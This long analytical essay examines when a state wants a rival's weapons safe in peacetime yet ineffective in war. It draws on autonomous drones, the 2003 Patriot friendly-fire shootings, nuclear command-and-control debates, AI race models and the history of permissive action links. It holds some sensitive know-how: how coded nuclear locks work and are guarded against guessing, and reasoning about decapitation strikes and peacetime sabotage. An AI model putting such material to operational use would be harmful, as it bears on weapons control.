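# Wanting a Rival's Weapons Safe in Peacetime and Ineffective in War

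## Why a state can want the same weapon to work and to fail

What a country wants from its rival's weapons depends on whether the two are at war. In peacetime, it wants them not to go off by accident, because an accident can kill people across the border or start a war that neither government wants. Once a war has begun, it wants them to fail, because a weapon that misses does its target no harm.

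Suppose an armed drone patrols near a disputed border. It flies a set route, searches the ground with a camera, and can pick out a vehicle and fire at it without waiting for an operator. In peacetime, the government on the other side wants the drone to keep to its route and to tell a tractor from a troop carrier. In a war, the same government wants the drone to get lost or to spend its missiles on a plywood decoy tank.

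The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs autonomous weapons in the American forces. It defines an "autonomous weapon system" as any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further help, even if an operator can override it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wrote that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and two months later Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the timetable for setting it up.

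### The terms, applied to one drone

*Safety* means freedom from unintended harm. The border drone is safe if it does not drop a missile on its own runway or attack a farmer's truck. The Department of Defense would call the attack on the truck an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

*Use control* consists of the devices and procedures that prevent unauthorized use of the weapon. On the drone, it might be a code that the ground crew must enter before the missiles will arm. *Controllability*, which includes use control, is the owner's ability to direct, limit, recall or shut down the drone. American policy calls for a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise to break off or seek instructions from the operator. It also calls for clear procedures for switching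 functions off, and for hardware and software that are protected against tampering. A drone could meet all of these requirements and still be unsafe, because its software might mistake a school bus for a troop carrier and the owner might learn of the error too late to recall it.

*Reliability* is the probability that the drone works as designed when its owner orders it to, so that the engine starts, the radio link holds and the missile leaves its rail. *Combat effectiveness* is how much the drone achieves against an enemy trying to defeat it. A drone can pass every test on the range and still achieve very little at a front where the enemy is *jamming* its radio link (drowning out the signal) or *spoofing* its satellite navigation (replacing the signal with a false one that the receiver accepts). Reliability is also distinct from safety. A drone that never left its hangar would be safe but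 useless, so the Department of Defense defines reducing failures as having fewer unintended engagements "while meeting mission objectives".

*Natural robustness* is an AI system's ability to keep working in unfamiliar conditions that nobody arranged, such as fog, or snow on a road that the drone's software has only processed in summer. *Adversarial robustness* is its ability to keep working when someone is deliberately trying to fool it, for instance with the plywood tank. A system that lacks either may be *brittle*, meaning it tends to fail sharply when its inputs differ from those it was built or trained for. A brittle drone might sort vehicles well through thickening mist and then, past some point, label a haystack as an armoured car. The word predates the current generation of AI. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience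 of air defence systems, used it in *Patriot Wars* for a machine's inability to deal reliably with unusual or ambiguous tactical situations.

The drone's owner has little reason to separate these kinds of trouble, since a drone that fires at the wrong vehicle has failed whatever the cause. In the American directive, "failure" covers human error, coding errors and malfunctions as well as jamming, spoofing and decoys, and the armed services must design AI that holds up both in real-world settings and against adversarial attack. A rival would benefit from preventing some of these failures and causing others.

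### Whom a failure hurts

Much depends on whom the drone harms. It may hurt its owner, by crashing on its base or firing at a friendly patrol. It may hurt the rival, by straying over the border and killing soldiers or villagers there. Or it may hurt a third party, such as a neutral neighbour or the crew of a fishing boat.

Arms control theorists hold that adversaries share an interest in each keeping control of its own weapons in peacetime. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, bases its proposals for military AI on the interest that all countries have in preventing inadvertent war. By 2021, drones had already figured in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. Such incidents can happen even when nothing malfunctions. As CNAS pointed out, an autonomous system can follow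 its programming exactly and still do something its commander would not have wanted from a human in the same position. For example, a border drone programmed to return fire would do so even while its government was trying to calm things down.

A malfunction that hurts only the weapon's owner, such as a drone blowing up on the owner's runway, may still cause trouble for a rival, because the owner could mistake it for an attack.

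War changes the value of only some of these failures. The rival now gains when the drone hits its owner's troops, but still loses when it hits the rival's own villagers. This limits the benefit of deceiving a drone, because a drone that has lost its way still comes down somewhere. If jamming turns it away from an ammunition depot and into a block of flats in the same town, it has moved the damage and may have made it worse. Third parties can suffer as well, as with the drones diverted into the Baltic states during the war over Ukraine. In wartime, a state therefore wants an enemy weapon either to miss without harming anybody or to hit the enemy's own side.

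### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, an automated US Army air defence system, twice hit its own side during the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its radar and computer track objects in the sky, classify them and guide interceptor missiles. In automatic mode, it fires unless a human stops it. Its job in 2003 was to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

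Late on 22 March 2003 (early on 23 March in Kuwait), a British Tornado jet on its way back from Iraq began its descent towards its base. The flight path matched the Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces how one weakness after another let the mistake through:

- The computer's criteria came from the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and fitted to the known threat from Iraq.
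- The battery sent the electronic query by which forces tell friend from foe, and the Tornado's equipment did not answer. It had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted version of the query that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the traffic around them.

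An electrical fault in an allied Tornado jet made it look like an incoming attack on the radar screen. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules.

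Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could keep tracking in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April a Patriot still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command center each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and grew more confident because their reports agreed, and the center ordered two missiles launched. Hawley instead describes a false missile track caused by radar interference. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired.

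In the terms above, Central Command's account is that people misidentified an aircraft. Hawley's is that they also lost control of the weapon, because the officer did not know, or did not remember, what lifting the safeguard would set off. Hawley, who led the Army's later study of the human side of these shootings, also explains how a plane was mistaken for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary left open.

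Patriot was also doing its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Including the two allied jets, Patriots made eleven engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. Measured against the 41,000 flights that coalition aircraft made, however, the error was rare, at about one in 20,000. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny chance of misidentification will eventually kill someone. The board also counted a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after its crew mistook the battery for an enemy one.

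As far as the investigations show, Iraq did not cause any of this, but an enemy would have reason to welcome it. The coalition lost two jets and three aircrew to its own missiles. It also lost some readiness, because launchers on standby need an extra order before they can fire. Pilots had to fear their own side's missiles as well. UPI (2003) reported that White's last e-mail home listed avoiding American Patriots among the pilot's top concerns.

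Friendly fire of this kind still happens. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reported that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, and that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March. Iranian officials announced the cause of the F-16's loss before Central Command did, which suggests they saw some value in publicising it.

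Whether an enemy of the United States would have wanted Patriot's faults to stay depends on the repair. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the friend-or-foe equipment and giving operators more control over a largely automatic process. Better identification saves allied aircraft, but it also lets crews fire with less hesitation, so an enemy would have reason to regret it. The effect of more human control is harder to judge. The board noted that heavy missile attacks would require the automatic design, and in such an attack an extra human decision could take time that the defenders do not have.

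### What a rival wants, property by property

Each part of the border drone raises the same difficulty. The table shows what the neighbouring government would want from four of these parts.

| Property of the drone | What the rival wants in peacetime | What the rival wants in war |
|---|---|---|
| Abort command | One that works every time, so that the owner can call off a stray drone | A way to send or imitate the command itself; failing that, one that the owner can still use at a ceasefire |
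| Target recognition in bad weather | Good enough that fog does not turn a tractor into a tank | Too poor to find its troops, but good enough to spare its civilians |
| Resistance to decoys | Some, if smugglers or militants might bait the drone into firing | None |
| Arming lock | Strong, so that no thief or rogue officer can fire | Strong against thieves, and slow to open for the owner |

Only the row on decoys shows a nearly clear-cut conflict between what a rival wants in peacetime and what it wants in war. The arming lock creates little conflict, since a lock that keeps thieves out does the rival little harm in war. With bad-weather recognition, the rival's wartime wishes conflict with each other. It wants the software to miss its soldiers but recognise its civilians, and software that cannot find soldiers in fog will probably not recognise civilians either.

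A state can stop gaining from improvements in a rival's weapons, and start losing from them, before war begins. Repairs normally last, so a government that expects war next year may already prefer that its rival leave a flaw unrepaired. A government that thinks war very unlikely and accidents fairly likely has reason to want the flaw repaired. Strategic models use a formula to describe when this change happens.

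The other question is how far engineers can make a weapon more controllable without also making it more effective in combat. Imbrie and Kania, in a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe this difficulty in terms of cooperation between great powers. Joint work on AI safety can reduce accidents and miscalculation, but it may also make machine learning more reliable and so help a competitor field more effective military AI sooner. They left aside how much different governments care about safety when deciding whether to field a weapon, though the effect of such help depends heavily on this. It reduces accidents if a government would fly the drone anyway, but it puts an armed drone on the border sooner if the government was waiting until the drone was safe.

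## When the interest reverses, according to strategic models

Suppose the owner of the border drone will fly it whatever anyone else does, and the neighbouring government has a software repair to offer. The repair makes the drone less likely to fire on a tractor by mistake, and also somewhat harder to fool in a war. Whether the neighbour gains by handing it over depends on five quantities, each covering the years in which the repair will be in use:

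- *w* is the probability of a war between the two countries.
- *Δa* is the amount by which the repair cuts the probability of a peacetime accident that harms the neighbour.
- *L* is what such an accident would cost the neighbour.
- *Δe* is the amount by which the repair raises the drones' combat effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *D* is the damage the neighbour would suffer in a war from drones working at full effectiveness.

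If peace holds, which has probability 1 − w, the repair saves the neighbour Δa × L on average. If war comes, the repair costs it Δe × D. The neighbour therefore gains when

(1 − w) × Δa × L > w × Δe × D

Solving for w gives the point of reversal, the probability of war above which the neighbour would rather the flaw stayed:

w* = (Δa × L) / (Δa × L + Δe × D)

As an invented example, suppose the repair cuts the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points (Δa = 0.02), and an accident would do 100 units of harm. The repair also adds 5 percentage points of effectiveness (Δe = 0.05) in a war where fully effective drones would do 500 units of damage. It therefore prevents 2 units of expected harm in peacetime and adds 25 units of damage in war, so the threshold chance of war is 2/27, or about 7.4 percent. At a 5 percent chance of war, the neighbour comes out slightly ahead, with an expected gain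 of 1.9 against an expected loss of 1.25. At 10 percent it comes out behind, with an expected gain of 1.8 against an expected loss of 2.5.

The threshold is low because the war in this example does so much more damage than the accident. It also moves a good deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Probability of war at which the interest reverses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The repair adds twice as much effectiveness (Δe = 0.10) | 3.8% |
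| An accident costs five times as much (L = 500) | 28.6% |
| The repair adds a tenth as much effectiveness (Δe = 0.005) | 44.4% |
| The repair adds no effectiveness (Δe = 0) | No reversal |

A government can do little about how destructive a war would be, but it can choose which repair to offer. Of the five quantities, Δe is therefore the one most worth working on. (A government might also hope to escape the choice by preparing sabotage in peacetime, to set off only if war came.)

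### Cases with no reversal

If a repair adds nothing to the drone's fighting power, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, and the neighbour gains unless war is certain. If the repair makes the drone worse at fighting, Δe is negative and the neighbour gains in wartime too. An arming lock that takes the crew several minutes to open might have this effect.

Nuclear strategists have long assumed that many safety measures make weapons less reliable in war. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes the "always/never dilemma" of ensuring that nuclear weapons always launch when the leadership orders it and never launch without its authority. Extra layers of authorization help prevent unauthorized launches, but they slow the response to an attack and leave the arsenal more exposed to a first strike. Arceneaux therefore holds that measures that improve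 safety and security very likely reduce reliability. A rival should welcome such measures in both peace and war.

Interest may also fail to reverse because of accidents during the war itself, which the condition has so far left out. Let Δb be the amount by which the repair cuts the probability of a wartime accident that harms the neighbour, and K the cost of that accident. The condition becomes

(1 − w) × Δa × L + w × Δb × K > w × Δe × D

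If Δb × K is at least as large as Δe × D, the neighbour gains however likely war is. In the worked example, with Δb also at 0.02, an accident would have to do at least 1,250 units of damage to meet this condition. That is two and a half times the damage that fully effective drones could do in the whole war, and far more than a stray missile from a drone could do.

If two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, an accidental or unauthorized nuclear launch might set off the full exchange that both governments were trying to avoid, so K would be about as large as D. The effectiveness of the rival's arsenal does harm only if its leaders order a nuclear attack. If the probability of such an order is q, the neighbour gains in wartime whenever Δb is greater than q × Δe. With q at 10 percent and Δe at 0.05, a safety measure is worth having if it cuts the chance of an accidental launch during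 the war by more than half a percentage point. Each increase in effectiveness also adds less harm than the one before. A country that would lose all its large cities to an arsenal working at 80 percent has little more to lose at 85 percent.

The argument that the interest never reverses for nuclear weapons is weaker for a government that plans to strike first. Such a government expects retaliation, so its q is close to one. It also hopes to face only a few surviving weapons, so it cares a great deal whether each of them works.

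### Attacking the people who could stop the war

American strategists argued over a version of this problem in the early 1980s, when they debated whether the United States should aim at the Soviet Union's leaders, headquarters and communications if a nuclear war began.

Attacking command was attractive because it looked much easier to destroy than the weapons. Analysts estimated that either superpower could incapacitate the other's command system with 1 to 5 percent of its arsenal. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* illustrates the most extreme form of this reasoning with an imagined hallway conversation. An adviser tells the president that the country's only real chance of survival is to attack first, because with luck the attack might paralyse Soviet command and destroy most Soviet offensive forces.

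John Steinbruner, of the Brookings Institution, and Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, gave reasons to doubt that anyone could manage such a war. Ball addressed the question in a 1981 paper, *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* According to the condensed version that LIN (1983) posted to an arms control mailing list, early American doctrine had concentrated on preventing nuclear war. Ball thought control would probably fail because the headquarters and radio links it depended on were more fragile than the missiles. Steinbruner's article *Nuclear Decapitation*, published in the winter of 1981, dealt mainly with American command, which he expected to break down after the first tens of explosions.

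These doubts weigh against attacking Soviet command. Without its leadership, the Soviet Union would still have its warheads. Submarine captains and missile crews who had lost contact with Moscow might fire on their own judgement, and nobody could order them to stop. A ceasefire requires someone on the Soviet side who is alive, knows roughly what has happened and can reach the crews.

The two camps disagreed about whether Soviet leaders might stop a nuclear war partway, and a rough calculation shows why that mattered. Suppose the Soviet Union would fire 1,000 warheads in a full exchange, and that destroying its command at the outset would prevent 300 launches. The United States then suffers 700 explosions. If it spares Soviet command, there is some chance, h, that Soviet leaders stop after 100, and the expected number of explosions is 1,000 − 900h. That is below 700 if h is greater than one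 in three, so anyone who thought a halt was less likely than that had a reason to attack Soviet command. The average probably understates the case for restraint, because a country might recover from 100 nuclear explosions but would hardly recover from 700 or 1,000.

Planning such an attack also has effects before any war. Arceneaux sorts nuclear states according to whether they give lower-level commanders the ability to fire in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. Late delegation is the safest for everyone else, because it guards against accidents and unauthorized launches and leaves time to calm a crisis. But it leaves the state less able to answer a first strike, so a government that fears an attack on its command has a reason to delegate sooner. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* similarly warns that a country's efforts to protect a vulnerable arsenal could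 cause an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war. In terms of the condition, the threat to command raises the probability of an accident in both peace and war, and the state making the threat bears part of that risk.

### Safer weapons on higher alert

The analysis so far assumes that the owner behaves the same way before and after the repair, but the owner's behavior may change. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules, including those on seat belts, had failed to reduce road deaths because better-protected drivers took more risks. A military may show a similar "posture effect" by putting more of its weapons on alert once they are safer.

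Suppose the drones' owner keeps 100 armed drones on patrol, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident over the period, so the chance of at least one accident is about 2 percent. A repair halves the risk for each drone. If the owner responds by flying 300 of them, the total risk rises to about 3 percent. The neighbour also faces three times as many armed drones near its border on the day a war starts. The posture effect therefore shrinks Δa, possibly below zero, and raises Δe, which harms the neighbour on both sides of the condition.

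Better safeguards make a government more confident that its weapons are secure, and it may then accept the reduced risks of keeping them readier to fire. Some American officials feared this about Soviet missiles. Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996), in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, called the trade-off between safety and readiness the most widely recognized drawback of helping a new nuclear state. The four authors, all serving American officers, still favoured offering help in some circumstances.

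The strength of the effect depends on what the rival was doing beforehand. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can each deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. Each can also choose between a more capable version and a tamer one that it understands well. Making the capable version safer means it causes fewer disasters when used, but may also lead a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have waited or used the tamer one. If the improvement is small, total risk can rise. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce total risk.

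They found that this level is lower when the two states are more hostile to each other. A bitter enemy is likely to be deploying the dangerous version already, so it has less room to respond by taking bigger risks, and the direct benefit outweighs that response. A milder rival may have been holding back because of the danger. This bears on the difficulty that Imbrie and Kania raised about great powers cooperating on AI safety, because safety help may reduce accidents most when it goes to the rival that a government is least willing to help, which is probably also the one with the highest w.

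### Condemn, strike or assist

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, applied this kind of reasoning to new nuclear states. They started from a drawback of nonproliferation rules, which deny countries access to critical materials and so make a country that builds a bomb anyway more likely to end up with an unsafe arsenal. The United States can then go on condemning the programme in the hope that the state gives it up, attack to keep the state from becoming a nuclear power, or accept that prevention has failed and help make the weapons safe.

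In their models the right choice depends on three factors:

- American preferences, which may be "purist" or "pragmatist". Roughly, a purist objects to any new nuclear state and a pragmatist will live with some of them.
- The type of state, meaning its size, its affinity with the United States and its tolerance for risk.
- The phase the programme has reached. Feaver and Niou distinguish the time before the state has a weapon, the time between building and deploying one, the deployment phase itself, and full deployment.

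Whether a state prefers to help or strike should depend on the phase of its rival's weapons programme. Before a weapon exists, there is nothing for safety help to protect, and offering it may encourage the programme. During deployment, the weapons are moving to new sites under new procedures, so an accident may be more likely than in storage. Once deployment is complete, an attack risks nuclear retaliation, which makes striking much less attractive relative to helping.

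Feaver and Niou model a small enemy of the United States, such as North Korea, separately. They use a signalling game, in which a player knows something about itself that its opponent has to infer from its actions. North Korea is unsure whether the American government would really attack, and Washington is unsure what North Korea would risk in order to deploy its weapons. The game has more than one equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone. North Korea prefers the equilibrium in which the United States never attacks, whatever type of government it has, while the United States prefers the one in which North Korea never deploys, whatever its type, and each tries to bring about the outcome it prefers.

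This makes it hard to time an offer of safety help. If Washington gets the outcome it wants, there is no deployed arsenal to make safe. An early offer would suggest that Washington expects to live with North Korean weapons, undercutting the threat meant to prevent them. If Washington waits until deployment, it leaves the weapons unsafe during what may be their most dangerous period.

The other options also carry accident risks. Frketic and colleagues, writing soon after the Korean nuclear crisis of 1993–94, pointed out that sanctions could strain a new nuclear state's resources and worsen its safety problems, and that a military attack could itself cause a nuclear detonation. They also expected an enemy to be suspicious of help, since it might well believe that the United States wanted to learn about its arsenal or gain enough control over it to stop it from being used. That fear is reasonable,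 because the helper would want such control in a war.

Later models treat help and restraint as parts of a bargain. In the theory of *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), deals to stop a nuclear programme are possible only where costly conflict would otherwise follow, and are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* covers technology races, in which a leader can sometimes share discoveries with a laggard in exchange for the laggard's promise not to pursue one kind of technology. The helper in such a deal gets something besides fewer accidents, so it might accept a repair that fails the simple condition.

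### Races to build a dangerous technology

The problem looks different before the weapon exists, when each government is still deciding how much safety to build in. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to develop a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as a new biological weapon or an advanced AI system.

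Each state has a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The probability that state 1 wins is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the race's "decisiveness". If m is zero, the outcome is a coin toss. If m is very large, the state with the better performance is certain to win. The winner then puts the technology to use. It works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for both states. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. The symbol η stands for enmity, or how much the state minds losing.

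In this model, a state nearly always gains when its rival spends more on safety, because a safer rival is less likely to win and less likely to cause a disaster if it does. The exception is a state whose own technology is so unsafe that it would do better to lose. The result follows from the assumption that safety reduces performance, which makes Δe negative. For military AI, that assumption is in dispute, since the same work may make a system both safer and harder to beat.

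Emery-Xu and colleagues found that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly raises a side's chance of winning. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and both sides know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (η), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of one-third, and the chance of disaster is about 67 percent. With a lead of 0.9, it chooses to be completely safe.

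The atomic bomb illustrates the point. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. Scientists in the rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would take, and they became more willing to put speed first.

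Knowledge of the rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete, but those that learn they are close may cut safety sharply to get ahead. In one set of simulations with high enmity, open information was safer up to a decisiveness of about 6, and secrecy was safer above that. The modelers' example of harmful secrecy is the American missile build-up of the late 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. In 1961 the Soviet Union turned out to have 4 and the United States 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

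If the losing state in the model also tests or uses the technology, the danger depends on how careful both states are. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so both spend less on it. This result applies closely to weapons such as drones, which both sides will field whoever is ahead. Higher enmity makes matters worse in every version of the model.

The historical cases are better as illustrations than as tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four, one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information. They use South Africa's secret nuclear programme to represent a close race with a capable leader, which is a strange way to describe it.

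*Safety Not Guaranteed* also reaches a different conclusion about close races. In its model, a laggard that is highly hostile and fairly capable cuts corners on safety because it can win only by taking risks. If it catches up, it can wait, and the shared risk falls. A laggard that is less hostile, or too far behind, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. So technical help that closes the gap might make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the laggard was and how good its chances were.

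Some experimental evidence supports worrying about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Their position in the race and earlier events in the game predicted unsafe choices, but their separately measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict them. The analyses were exploratory, and people playing a game in an experiment may behave very differently from a defence ministry.

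Recent models differ on whether a greater danger makes rivals more careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh thought their results might also apply to AI competition between the United States and China.

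If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can hold to a safe pace, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. If the risk is constant once the firms outrun safety research, two evenly matched firms are both better off pacing themselves when the risk exceeds (1 − g) × (α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both race. For example, if safety research moves at half of top speed and racing raises profits by 10 percent a year, the threshold is a 5 percent risk of disaster a year.

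One way to make such a competition safer is to speed up safety research, which favours pacing. The other is to lower the risk from technology that has already outrun the research, but this favours racing, which is the posture effect again. Even very fast safety research does not rule out racing. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as early as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so, and this region grows as the catastrophic risk increases. The disagreement seems to come from what a player can gain by waiting. In a winner-takes-all race, a firm that expects its rival to deploy anyway will face the catastrophe whether or not it waits, so the danger gives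 it no reason to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other, slow down and start again, and one firm's pause can lead the other to pause.

The value of winning matters too. In the two-country model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so it gives up little when W is small. Self-interest can lead both countries in this model to a moratorium. More competitors may instead increase the emphasis on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

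### The trouble with w

The reversal condition depends on the probability of war (w), which nobody can estimate reliably. In the worked example, an official who puts w at 3 percent should offer the repair, while one who puts it at 15 percent should withhold it. Neither could prove the other wrong, even afterwards, because a single war or a single long peace is consistent with both estimates.

The chance of war and the cut in accidents also have to cover the same period. A 1 percent chance of war each year is below the 7.4 percent threshold, but over a service life of twenty years it comes to about 18 percent, well above the threshold. If the 2-point cut in accidents is a total for those twenty years, an official who compared the yearly chance of war with the threshold would reach the wrong answer.

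The condition also leaves out any bargaining leverage a rival might gain if the risk of its weapons going off without an order made other governments more cautious about confronting it.

A larger problem is that safety help may change w, the chance of war. Accidents can start wars, so a repair that prevents them makes war less likely, and contact between the two sides' engineers might help as well. But a government that trusts its weapons more may be more willing to threaten others with them. If the accident risk before the repair is 5 percent, the drones are 60 percent effective and the chance of war is 5 percent, the repair lowers the neighbour's expected loss from 19.75 units to 19.1. That gain would disappear if the repair also raised the chance of war to 5.2 percent, and would be about six times as large if it lowered the chance to 4 percent. A neighbour deciding whether to share the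 repair should therefore consider how the owner will behave with a drone it trusts, as well as how often the drone will cause an accident.

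## What safety devices did to the performance of older weapons

A government that wants a rival's weapons to cause fewer accidents without becoming more effective in war needs a repair with a small Δe. Engineers have been adding safety devices to weapons for more than a century, and their experience gives some idea of which repairs qualify. Some devices barely changed fighting power, some reduced it and some increased it. Others prevented accidents but gave the enemy a new way to attack.

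### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The first American nuclear weapons needed no lock because crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the bomb until late in the operation, often until the aircraft was on its way to the target. When a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this arrangement the ultimate in safety, since no weapon existed until someone put it together. But assembly took time, and as fear of a surprise attack grew, designers built the nuclear material into the weapons so that they would be ready at once.

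By the early 1960s the United States had placed complete nuclear weapons across Europe, some of them on allied aircraft and missiles. Bellovin (2004) writes in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents a weapon from being armed without the right number, was originally meant to control those allies.

In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy decided to put locks on all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records the decision and includes the advice behind it, from the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The programme would cost about $23 million. Wiesner listed four things that a lock might do:

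- stop a deranged individual from using a weapon;
- satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control;
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat;
- make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops. Protection against seizure would need more work, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to get around the lock.

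In the basic design, a small decoder sits deep inside the weapon, where nobody can reach it without taking the weapon apart. A cable connects it to a socket nearer the surface. A switch in the decoder interrupts a circuit needed for arming, so the weapon cannot build up the electrical charge that fires its detonators. The crew plugs a control box into the socket and enters a number, and the switch closes if the number is right. Some early weapons used a simpler mechanical combination lock that covered the socket for an arming plug.

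An early electromechanical lock took a four-digit code, so a thief who tried one code every ten seconds could get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Later types therefore limited the number of tries. They also let aircrews enter the code from the cockpit, and let owners change the code or relock the weapon. Six-digit versions accepted several codes, so a headquarters could unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. The latest type took twelve digits. In the most advanced designs, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

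Military leaders disliked the idea. A 1961 State Department memorandum described the Joint Chiefs of Staff as suspicious of anything that might let someone bypass the established chain of command. They also worried about readiness. If an attack destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, or cut its communications, a crew with a working weapon and a valid reason to fire might be unable to use it. Limiting the number of tries adds another danger, since a frightened crew could use them up by mistyping the code, or a saboteur could do so by deliberately entering wrong ones.

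Wiesner separated the lock from the problem of delivering its code. The lock was generally agreed to be simple enough not to reduce the weapon's "inherent reliability", but the weapon would not work if the code never arrived. Wiesner answered that a headquarters able to send an order to fire could also send the code. If necessary, the government could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness and the looser control of 1962.

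The loss of fighting power therefore depends mostly on who holds the code. American Minuteman missiles show how far an owner can go to avoid that loss. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the panel that unlocked these missiles for launch had to be set to eight zeros, which every crew knew. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable or launch a Minuteman, but the evidence favours Blair. He quoted a 1973 technical manual that gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and an official history of Strategic Air Command that describes the removal of the code from launch centers in 1977. The command made the change because it wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty and needed another safeguard while only one was awake.

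A lock with a code that everyone knows cannot keep its owner from firing in a war, but it also does little to prevent unauthorized use in peacetime. A rival might know that the missiles had locks but not where the codes were kept, so it would have trouble telling such a lock from one with a secret code.

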